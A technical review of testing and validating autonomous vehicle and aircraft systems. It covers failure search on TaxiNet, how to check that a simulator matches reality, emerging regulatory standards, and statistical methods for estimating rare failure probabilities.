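Guided search does not always beat random sampling. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier study in which reinforcement learning had beaten random tests, and confirmed the result only after redesigning the learning method. Random sampling takes little effort, so a team should run it first and adopt a guided method only if it does better.

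### What the search found in TaxiNet

Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues a version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so they did not know where its gaps might be. They varied six parameters: sideways position, distance along the runway, heading, time of day, cloud type and amount of rain. The roughly 4,000 random runs described earlier were enough to find many failures.

Plotting the scores against each parameter explained many of the failures. Dim light caused the poor early-morning runs. TaxiNet also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, obscuring the centre-line and edge markings.

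TaxiNet's performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because it rose and fell from hour to hour even though the runway was bright. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and then moved across it. They ran the same set of clear-sky tests with and without simulated shadows, and the fluctuations disappeared when the shadows were removed.

The team repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering controller.

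The team then trained new versions on fresh pictures from the scenario program, using the same number of pictures as before.

| Version | Training pictures | Met the ten-second requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Drawn at random from the scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Spread evenly over the scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Extra pictures from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

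Retraining removed the dependence on time and cloud. The specialised version rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still strayed several metres from the line there. It also did worse than the generic and Halton versions along the rest of the runway. Continuing to train the generic version on extra intersection pictures lowered its pass rate from 82% to 73%. A team therefore has to search the whole scenario again after a repair.

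Cross-entropy search found the intersection without help. After about 1,200 runs on the generic version, it was drawing 79% of its starting positions from the stretch between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, which is a tenth of the runway. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though this TaxiNet was only a prototype.

### Crashes that reveal nothing

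In road scenarios the search often controls other vehicles, and the easiest way for it to cause a crash is to drive one of them into the tested car. *AuthSim* (2025) calls such crashes meaningless, because they have nothing to do with how the tested car drives.

Humeniuk and colleagues filter them out with a rule about safe distance. When another car cuts in ahead, the crash counts only if the gap at that moment was at least

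$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a} + v_f\,\tau + d_{\min}$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the tested car behind, $v_l$ is the speed of the car in front, $a$ is the braking rate (5 m/s²), τ is the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and $d_{\min}$ is a margin of 5 metres. If the tested car is doing 25 metres per second and the other cuts in at 20, the safe gap is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 15 metres is the other driver's fault, so the tool discards it.

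With a budget of 4,000 runs, a genetic algorithm, which generates new tests from the most successful earlier ones, found more valid failures than random search or a reinforcement-learning search that earned the same reward for every crash. Reinforcement learning found more than the genetic algorithm when it was rewarded only for valid crashes, and adding a search over starting positions and speeds raised its total by another 60–70%.

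These filters depend on how hard the vehicle is assumed to brake. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) assumes 6.5 m/s², while *ReactBench-AD* (2026) allows up to 8. Stopping from 25 m/s takes about 62 metres at 5 m/s², 48 at 6.5 and 39 at 8, so the same crash can look avoidable in one study and unavoidable in another. Even with the strongest braking, *ReactBench-AD* classes 22% of samples in one data set and 28% in another as unavoidable when the hazard is half a second away.

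Tests can also be too easy. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a car that joins a main road at constant speed without responding to traffic. If the approaching car is far enough away, there is no collision and the joining car passes the test.

### Many copies of one failure

A search that has found a failure tends to find the same one again. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 53 collisions with Apollo, of which only 14 were unique; an older tool found 30, of which 4 were unique. Humeniuk and colleagues turned each failed run into a list of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collides", and grouped similar lists. This reduced about 200 failures per driving system to about 12 patterns.

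The number of distinct failures a search finds depends heavily on how "distinct" is defined. Ghazal and colleagues used a small language model to write scenarios for two other cars, and a larger model to give it new directions whenever progress stalled. About 91% of the runs ended in a crash, compared with 79% for a genetic search and 64% for an earlier language-model tool. They counted about 404 distinct failures per batch of some 450 scenarios, but they defined "distinct" by the planned positions and speeds of the other cars, so many of the 404 could come from one weakness in the tested car. Their rough test found that the tested car could have avoided only about 40% of the crashes at its normal speed, and 80% when it drove a fifth slower.

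It is also unclear how much the larger model helped. Scenarios written with its guidance led to crashes slightly less often than those written without it, but the model was used only when the search was going badly.

Variations of a known failure are useful after a repair, when engineers want to know whether the fault is gone or only the recorded run now passes. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) generates such variations. Of 180 attempts, 94 triggered a failure, compared with 87 for a language model given only a summary and a fault label. On the stricter test of reproducing the same root cause, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

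### Parameters nobody thought to vary

Esen and Liao's object detector usually failed to recognise animals, because its training pictures contained none. A search over the pedestrians' positions and speeds might never reveal this failure.

TaxiNet's testers were luckier because, although none of their six parameters was a shadow or a runway intersection, varying the time of day moved the shadow and varying the starting distance put some aircraft near the intersection. If every run had started at the same place, the intersection might never have appeared. They would also have missed the shadow problem if the simulator had not drawn shadows. Simulation alone does not show whether the failures it finds recur on a real runway. A search covers only the parameters included in the scenario, so teams can reduce the risk of missing failures by asking people who operate the system what varies in practice.

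### Why an empty search gives no failure probability

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters and found a near-collision in 18. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot was below the other aircraft when he began to climb. Lee and colleagues say they are uncertain whether a near-collision was impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search missed one.

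A guided search that finds no failures does not establish a failure rate, however long it runs. The 2,995-run rule applies only to independent runs that resemble actual use, whereas a guided search chooses each run based on earlier results. It might spend 2,900 runs on extreme headings and only a few near the runway intersection. TaxiNet's scores fell abruptly there, so good scores on either side would not direct the search toward it.

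The share of searches that find a failure is not a failure rate either. The 18% for ACAS X comes from encounters that Lee and colleagues chose as likely to lead to a near-collision and then steered towards one. When other researchers simulated nearly 6 million encounters with another version of ACAS X, without steering them, about 0.017% led to a near-collision, roughly a thousandth of the 18%.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and it limits the probability of each failing sequence separately, not their total. A million different sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to a failure probability of one in 1,000.

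## Checking that the simulator can be trusted

Every TaxiNet failure described so far happened in a simulator, and a real runway might give different results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem in driving and describes two ways that differences between simulation and reality can mislead a team. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures, which gives false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that never happen in reality, and engineers then spend their time on faults in the simulator. TaxiNet's trouble with shadows could be a false alarm if the simulator draws shadows darker than a real camera records them.

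### Where simulation and reality differ

The gap has at least four parts, and each needs its own check.

| Part of the gap | How it could mislead TaxiNet's testers | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | The simulator leaves out tyre marks that partly cover the real centre-line | The network's estimates on real and simulated pictures from the same spot |
| Vehicle physics | The simulated nose wheel grips wet pavement too well | The paths of the real and simulated aircraft after identical steering commands |
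| Behaviour of others | Simulated ground vehicles always give way | Speeds, gaps and reactions in recorded and simulated traffic |
| Frequency of situations | It rains in one simulated run in three, but more often at the airport | The mix of situations in the scenario program and in the airport's records |

Better graphics and physics do nothing for the last row, which depends on the scenario program.

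*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) adds computing delay to the list. The driving software may run on a faster computer in the simulator than in the car. At 25 metres per second, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds means the car travels 5 metres further before the brakes respond.

Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 193 of the 235 studies they reviewed address a single part, most often perception. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as how well the sensor data match and how the car then drives. As a result, there is little evidence on whether more realistic images make a simulated test more likely to produce the same verdict as a real one.

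### Validating a simulator for a stated use

No simulator is valid for every purpose. One with crude graphics may be good enough to test TaxiNet's steering controller, which only needs a position and a heading, and useless for testing the network. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, therefore judges a simulation by its intended use. Its annex on simulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, contains most of the following procedure:

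1. State what the simulator is supposed to show, and over what range of each parameter.
2. Choose real runs across that range, record them, and recreate each one in the simulator from the same starting conditions. These should not be the runs that the team used to tune the simulator.
3. Compare the outputs of each component as well as the outcome. The annex suggests detection rates, positions and speeds over time, and the moment when braking starts.
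4. Set a limit on the acceptable difference, preferably before seeing the results, and justify it for this use.
5. Estimate the error that remains and add a safety margin for it.

Comparing components matters because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the simulated pictures push TaxiNet's steering half a metre to the left, and the simulated wheel pulls half a metre to the right. The simulated aircraft will follow the same path as the real one until the light or the speed changes.

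*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator made of individually credible models may not be credible as a whole, because errors can add up. It reviews ways to find which parts most influence the result. The Morris method, for example, starts from random parameter values, changes one parameter at a time, records how much the result changes, and repeats this from other random starting points. With 6 parameters and 10 starting points, that takes 10 × (6 + 1) = 70 runs. The parameters that change the result most are the ones to measure most carefully in the real world.

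The last step depends on the kind of claim. If the simulated aircraft can appear up to 0.4 metres closer to the centre-line than the real one would be, it has to stay within 1.1 metres in simulation to support a claim of 1.5 metres in reality. For a failure rate, the rule is:

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + q$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$ are the chances that a run fails in reality and in simulation, and $q$ is the chance that a run passes in simulation but would fail in reality. Suppose a team completes 2,995 simulated runs without a failure, which puts $p_{\text{sim}}$ below 0.001 at 95% confidence. It then repeats 299 randomly chosen runs in reality and none fails, which puts $q$ below 0.01 at the same confidence. The team can claim a real failure rate below 0.011, which is eleven times the bound from simulation alone. Its confidence in that claim is only about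 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

Further simulated runs would barely improve this. Getting $q$ below 0.001 the same way would take 2,995 real runs, and a team able to do that many would have little need for the simulator. Measuring the error in each component gives more information per real run than recording a pass or fail, so it can reduce the number of runs needed. However, the team then has to justify assuming that the errors stay similar in situations it did not repeat.

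### Repeating simulated tests with a real car

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated and real runs of a car driven by Baidu's Apollo system. They scanned a Californian test track and built a simulated copy of it. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. They varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

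About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs broke this requirement. The team chose seven cases and repeated each one several times on the track, using a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian. The borderline cases had passed in simulation but had settings close to those of failed runs.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
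|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The cases that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The cases that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose which cases to test on the track, where setup took eight people half a day and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

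The study is much weaker evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted. Even if the 15 runs count as independent, one failure among them is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%, by the exact binomial bound. A low rate of false passes would still matter, because nearly all simulated runs pass. If 2% of the roughly 1,270 passing cases were actually unsafe, the simulator would have missed about 25 unsafe cases, almost as many as the 26 or so it found. Ruling out a 2% rate would take 149 track runs without a failure, or 25 to 37 hours of driving.

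Adding a safety margin would not have made the simulator usable either. In one run of the third borderline case, the car came 3.91 metres closer to the pedestrian than it had in simulation. To allow for an error of that size, the team would have to require a distance of 6.41 metres in simulation, and none of the seven cases reached that distance.

Some of the difference arose because a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing. Two runs that differ by 1 metre at a single moment, or by a constant delay of 1 second, have a distance of 1. The real runs were 5 to 11 away from their simulations, while simulations of the same run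 averaged 1.1 to 3.7 from one another. A tight enough bound on this distance would let engineers apply a temporal-logic result from the simulator to the car, but Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough.

The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope badly. The team also suspected GPS errors in the starting position, sparser data from the simulated laser scanner, and the different computers running Apollo.

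The team also investigated the six unsafe track runs. In one, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four it kept switching between giving way and going ahead. Each of the two cases that had failed in simulation failed on the track for different reasons in different runs. A matching verdict in simulation and on the track is therefore not enough to show that the simulator reproduced the fault.

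### Simulators built from recordings

Since that study, researchers have built simulators from recorded drives. Some of these simulators reconstruct a particular street, often with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that can be redrawn from nearby viewpoints. Others use a world model, a network trained to generate the next camera picture from earlier pictures and the car's movement. *WorldLens* (2025) describes how a world model can run in a closed loop, in which the driving system reads the generated video and issues a command, the simulator updates the car's position, and the world model generates the next picture. The run ends when the car completes its route, hits something or leaves the road.

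Reconstructed scenes come close to the original recordings. *RealEngine* (2025) scored a driving system's plans on real and reconstructed sensor data, and the scores differed by about 1%. The car did not follow the plans in this test, so small errors could not build up.

*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) let errors build up and measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real route. It used 50 clips in which the car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in. Running the perception software on simulated sensor data gave only slightly different drift from feeding in recorded perception results. Both versions used the same simulated traffic and vehicle physics, so the comparison measures only the error from the simulated sensors, not the error from traffic or physics. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested a camera-based system in a closed loop on a reconstructed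 urban scene, and its driving was closer to the real recording than in an ordinary simulator.

For world models, *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared the plans that a driving system made from real pictures with those it made from the simulator's versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of pictures. That is high agreement for a single decision, but one wrong decision to go can cause a crash, and in the closed loop the system makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, or about 56 in half a minute. If the disagreements were independent, 43% of half-minute runs would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which would lower that figure.

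A simulator may still be useful for choosing between systems if it ranks them correctly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a paper on the carmaker's own simulator, compared six versions of a driving model in simulation and on the road. It reports correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because versions that scored higher in simulation had fewer faults on the road. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the weaker correlation runs from about −0.1 to −0.98. The racing paper warns of "performance flips", where the system that wins in simulation loses in reality. Even a perfect ranking would not validate a failure rate, because the simulator could understate every version's failures tenfold without changing the ranking.

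A simulator that produces realistic video still needs these comparisons. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, questions the assumption that a higher score on a standard measure of video quality means a better simulator.

### What the new standard and the UN rules ask for

In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* announced ISO/PAS 34506:2026. The standard gives developers and regulators a common method for qualifying a "virtual test environment", the simulator and the tools around it. It covers how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how people use it. Each of these can go wrong separately. A simulator might match track tests well and then change in an undocumented update, or a team might validate it on dry roads and use it for snow. The standard is for road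 vehicles, but its principles are meant to apply to aviation and shipping too.

ISO/PAS 34506 can support an application under the UN's new rules for automated driving, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, but it doesn't replace their requirements. Highways News reports that the rules require evidence from virtual, track and road tests, and proof that the test environments are credible. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* reports that the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to document the simulator's scope, assumptions, limitations, numerical errors and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no accuracy threshold but requires quality proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and stands to gain from such rules.

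The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the US, told the American road-safety regulator that the draft gives no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. It also called the simulation requirements too prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but its first complaint is fair, because two manufacturers could document the same simulation error and disagree about whether it is acceptable. Regulators have not settled this either. In May 2026, a workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points still to be agreed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

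Independent critics worry more about who checks the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026) warned the same regulator that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. The warning covers the whole safety argument, including any simulation results. Barbedienne and colleagues make a similar criticism of five earlier frameworks for simulation credibility, including a NASA standard and a European Commission regulation. They find that these frameworks rely largely on developers' reports on their own models and lack a systematic way to judge a simulator built from several models.

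Their criticism doesn't cover ISO/PAS 34506, but an assessor can also ask a team that uses it who repeated the comparison with real runs, and whether they tested the whole simulator or only its parts. Regulation 171 lets the assessor test the complete simulator and request repeat tests if its results don't match physical ones well enough.

### When the simulator has the same blind spots

Learned simulators raise a harder problem because they may share training data with the component they test. A world model trained on recordings with few runway intersections might draw an unbroken centre-line across the intersection where TaxiNet left the runway, and TaxiNet would then steer straight through in the simulation. Comparing the simulated images with real pictures of that intersection would expose the error, but a team with few recordings of intersections may not have any such pictures.

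Comparing a driving system's plans for a real picture and its simulated version can still miss a problem. Esen and Liao's detector failed to recognise animals because its training data contained none. If a world model removes a deer from a real picture, and the driving system fails to detect the deer in the original, the two plans will agree even though both are wrong. The plans therefore also have to be checked against the truth, such as what a person sees in the real picture.

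A simulator's average error isn't enough to tell how many failures it will miss. Suppose a driving system fails in one situation in 1,000, and the world model renders one situation in 100 so inaccurately that any failure there doesn't show up. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, the simulator misses about 1% of the failures, which hardly matters. But if the system fails only in situations that the world model renders badly, the simulator can miss every failure, however many runs are made. Knight and Leveson found a similar overlap in separately written programs, which failed on some of the same inputs.

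Test results from a simulator can be less trustworthy if the driving system was also trained in it. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes using a world model both to train driving models and to score them. A driving model trained this way may learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes, and a test in the same simulator would score it higher for doing so.

A team can look for shared blind spots by recreating known real failures, such as crashes and near misses, and counting how many recur in the simulator. Each one that doesn't recur needs an explanation. For failures that haven't happened yet, the team needs tests that don't depend on the shared data. These can use a conventional simulator with hand-built objects, recordings from other places and cameras, or real objects on a track. For example, if the training pictures contain no animals, a dummy deer on a track is a better test than generating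 more simulated miles.

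## Estimating a small failure probability from simulation

A team that trusts its simulator can use it to estimate how often the system fails. The simplest way is plain Monte Carlo sampling: draw situations as often as they occur in service, run each one, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the true failure probability is $p$ and the $N$ runs are independent, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by $p$) is

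$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

A relative error of 10% therefore takes about $100/p$ runs. The specialised version of TaxiNet left the runway in 0.5% of runs, so estimating its failure probability this precisely takes 20,000 runs, or a week of simulated taxiing. A failure probability of one in a million takes 100 million runs, or 95 years. The failure-free formula requires only 3 million runs for the same probability, but a system that fails that often has just a 5% chance of completing them without a failure.

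### Drawing dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. Like a guided search, it concentrates on dangerous conditions, but it also records how much more often each condition occurs in the simulation than in the real world, and corrects the estimate for the difference.

Suppose a system faces one disturbance, such as a sideways gust, that follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The system fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of 1.02 in a million. The team proceeds as follows:

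1. Choose a sampling distribution that makes failures common. Here, a normal distribution with mean 4.75 and standard deviation 1 will do.
2. Draw disturbances from it and simulate each one. About half the runs fail.
3. Give each failing run a weight, which is the ordinary probability density $f$ of its disturbance divided by the density $g$ in the sampling distribution.
4. Add up the weights of the failing runs and divide by the number of all runs.

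In this example the weight of a disturbance $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{g(x)} = e^{-4.75x + 11.28}$$

A run that fails at $x = 5$ has a weight of 3.8 in a million, so it counts as 0.0000038 of a failure. Half of all runs fail, and their average weight is about 2 in a million, so the estimate is about 1 in a million, which is correct. The error now depends on how much the weights vary. Here, about 540 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, compared with about 100 million for plain sampling.

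### The failure region that the sampler misses

Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance is below −4.75. The true failure probability doubles to 2.03 in a million. The sampler centred on 4.75 would need about $10^{21}$ draws to produce one value below −4.75, so its estimate stays at about 1.02 in a million. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, and nothing in the output shows that the sampler has missed half of the failure probability.

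In theory the method is still unbiased, because the sampler could draw such a value. If it did, that run would have a weight of about 500 trillion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even though the sampler produces many more failures than before.

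Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show the same thing happening in practice. One of their test cases is a controlled pendulum that random pushes can topple to the left or right. A sampler trained by the cross-entropy method learned to push only one way. Its estimate was about half the true failure rate and varied very little between trials. Their own sampler chooses each push according to the pendulum's current state, so it pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans. They ran ten trials of each method, with 50,000 runs per trial.

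| Failure | True probability, per 100,000 runs | Error of plain sampling | Error of cross-entropy sampler | Error of state-dependent sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum falls | 2.0 | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car hits pedestrian | 5.9 | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collide | 2.2 | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 hits the ground | 6.6 | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

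For the pendulum, plain sampling is visibly unreliable, and the cross-entropy sampler gives wrong estimates that look precise. Each "true" value is itself an estimate from 10 million plain runs. The pendulum failed in about 200 of those runs, so its "true" value has an error of about 7%. The aircraft case assumed perfect perception, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with a camera and a neural network.

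A team that knows about both regions can get the correct total by drawing half the disturbances around 4.75 and half around −4.75, again with about 540 runs. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a method that automatically adapts a mixture of several sampling distributions, and reports accurate estimates in numerical examples for probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000.

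Another precaution is to draw some runs from the ordinary distribution. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does this for Go2, a four-legged robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10. However, the ordinary draws rarely hit the missing region. In the example above, 54 of them have about a 1-in-18,000 chance of doing so.

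### Training traffic to be dangerous

A drive involves thousands of decisions by other road users, and the weight of a run is the product of their weights. If the sampler alters every decision a little, the products vary so much from run to run that the estimate becomes useless.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) avoids this by altering very few decisions. The simulated cars normally behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At a dangerous moment, a neural network sets the probability that one selected car makes an aggressive move, such as cutting in. If real drivers would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the simulated car does so once in 10, a crash that follows counts as 0.001 of a crash.

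Most moments in traffic carry no risk, so the network learns nothing about crashes from them. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined up the rest, so they call the method "dense". In a related task, where the goal was to find crashes without estimating their rate, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes where ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

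The training reward favours sampling distributions that make the estimate less variable. A crash with a large weight makes the estimate more variable, so a network can get a better reward by never producing that crash. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own training data, it underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate policy that made the aggressive move 1% of the time throughout training.

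On a simulated two-lane highway, with 400 metres of driving per test, plain sampling needed 190 million tests to get the 90% interval within 30% of the estimate. Sampling with the trained traffic needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout. These counts exclude the training simulation, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the same traffic also made testing a second driving model about 1,000 times faster, without retraining.

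To check for bias, the team compared the result with 234 million plain tests on the highway, and the two agreed. At the measured crash rate of 0.158 per million tests, those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could not detect a bias much smaller than 25%. Comparisons of individual crash types relied on even fewer crashes.

The largest claimed reduction in the number of tests, by a factor of about 100,000, comes from a real car driven among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The crash-rate estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Plain testing on the first track would have taken 25 million tests of a 4-kilometre loop, so nobody could directly check the crash-rate estimate for that track. The tests used simplified traffic models. Because the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, the tests covered its decisions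 and steering among other vehicles but not its ability to see them. The study varied road layout and traffic but not weather.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) later applied two related methods, adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based sampler, to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where plain sampling found none. A team still needs correct importance weights to estimate a failure rate from those failures.

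### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting methods break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, without requiring a chosen sampling distribution. *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) introduced subset simulation, the version that engineers use most for structures.

In the one-sided example, the team first draws 1,000 ordinary disturbances and keeps the largest 100. These all exceed about 1.28. It then makes small random changes to those 100, following the ordinary probabilities but rejecting any change that falls below 1.28, until it has 1,000 disturbances above that level. The largest 100 of these exceed about 2.33. Further rounds reach 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. In the last batch, about 102 of the 1,000 disturbances exceed 4.75, so the estimate is

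$$0.1^5 \times 0.102 = 1.02 \times 10^{-6}$$

If the runs in each batch were independent, this would give a relative error of about 23%, and reaching 10% would take about 32,000 runs. More runs are needed in practice because each changed disturbance resembles the one it came from. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a page in a statistics library's documentation, notes that the method can need more runs than importance sampling and that no simple formula gives its error. A team can gauge the error by repeating the whole procedure several times and seeing how much the answers differ.

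Some simulators produce new random events throughout a run. With these, splitting saves the simulator's state each time a run reaches a level closer to failure, then continues from that state several times with different random events. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that efficiency depends heavily on where the team places these levels.

Splitting also needs a score that improves steadily as failure approaches. If large disturbances in either direction cause failure, scoring them by absolute value finds both failure regions, while scoring them by signed value finds only the upper one. Scoring would be harder at TaxiNet's runway intersection. If an aircraft steers well until it reaches the intersection and then turns off sharply, splitting can discard starting positions just short of the intersection in the first round because they score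 as far from failure.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written score with one learned from examples of failures and normal cases. On a network that reads handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of subset simulation with a tuned conventional score. The method needs labelled failures to start from, which a team may not have for a very reliable system. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the estimate can rise above the true probability. The bound stays valid if the team stops early, provided the estimate at each stage isn't too high on average. However, it doesn't protect against an estimate that is too low, which is the protection a safety claim needs.

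### From an estimate to a guarantee

Statistical model checking adds a guarantee to sampling by calculating an interval for the probability that a system meets a formal requirement, such as "always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre-line". A program simulates runs and checks each one against the requirement. The team can either fix the number of runs and accept the resulting interval width, or use a sequential method, which keeps simulating runs until the interval reaches a chosen width.

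*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods that existing tools use. For an interval of plus or minus 0.01 at 95% confidence, a common formula called the Okamoto bound requires 18,445 runs. The exact binomial interval is just as sound and requires at most 9,701.

Many tools instead recalculate the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This is unsound because the width depends on the results so far. The simplest textbook interval has zero width when every run has passed, so a program using it without a minimum sample size would stop after the first run if that run passed. Budde and colleagues found that only 2 of 10 tools used a sound method by default in the sequential setting.

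A team that only needs a yes-or-no answer can use the sequential probability ratio test, which allows it to check the results after every run. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, such as 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. After each run, the program recalculates how much better the acceptable rate explains the results than the unacceptable one. With error rates of about 5%, a system passes after 1,961 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 924 runs to the number required to pass. Three failures in the first 800 runs would reject the system. If the true failure rate lies between the two chosen rates, the test can give either answer.

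These binomial methods don't work directly with importance sampling, where each failure has a different weight. The usual normal approximation can also fail badly. Budde and colleagues tried it on a quantity whose average comes mostly from an outcome with a 1-in-1,000 chance. With 500 samples, the 95% interval contained the true average only 39% of the time, which is also the chance that the samples include the rare outcome.

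*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of weighted runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such guarantees, requires a limit on the weight of any failing run. In the one-sided example the limit is 12.6 in a million, and about 24,000 runs give a 95% upper bound 0.1 in a million above the estimate. But that limit comes from knowing that the system never fails below 4.75. If the team knows only that a tenth of its draws are ordinary, the limit is 10, and even an upper bound 1 in a million above the estimate takes about 150 trillion runs.

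### Building long scenarios from short ones

Long scenarios are slow to simulate, and many share the same parts. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulate the parts separately and combine the results. Their parts are a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve.

A car that leaves the straight road fast also enters the intersection fast, so multiplying the pass rates of the parts would be wrong. The method instead weights the intersection runs to match the speeds at which cars leave the straight. If 40% of cars leave it at high speed but only 10% of the intersection runs began that way, each of those runs counts four times. The method also carries forward the history that the requirement depends on, such as whether the car has already nearly stopped when a rule allows at most one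 near-stop.

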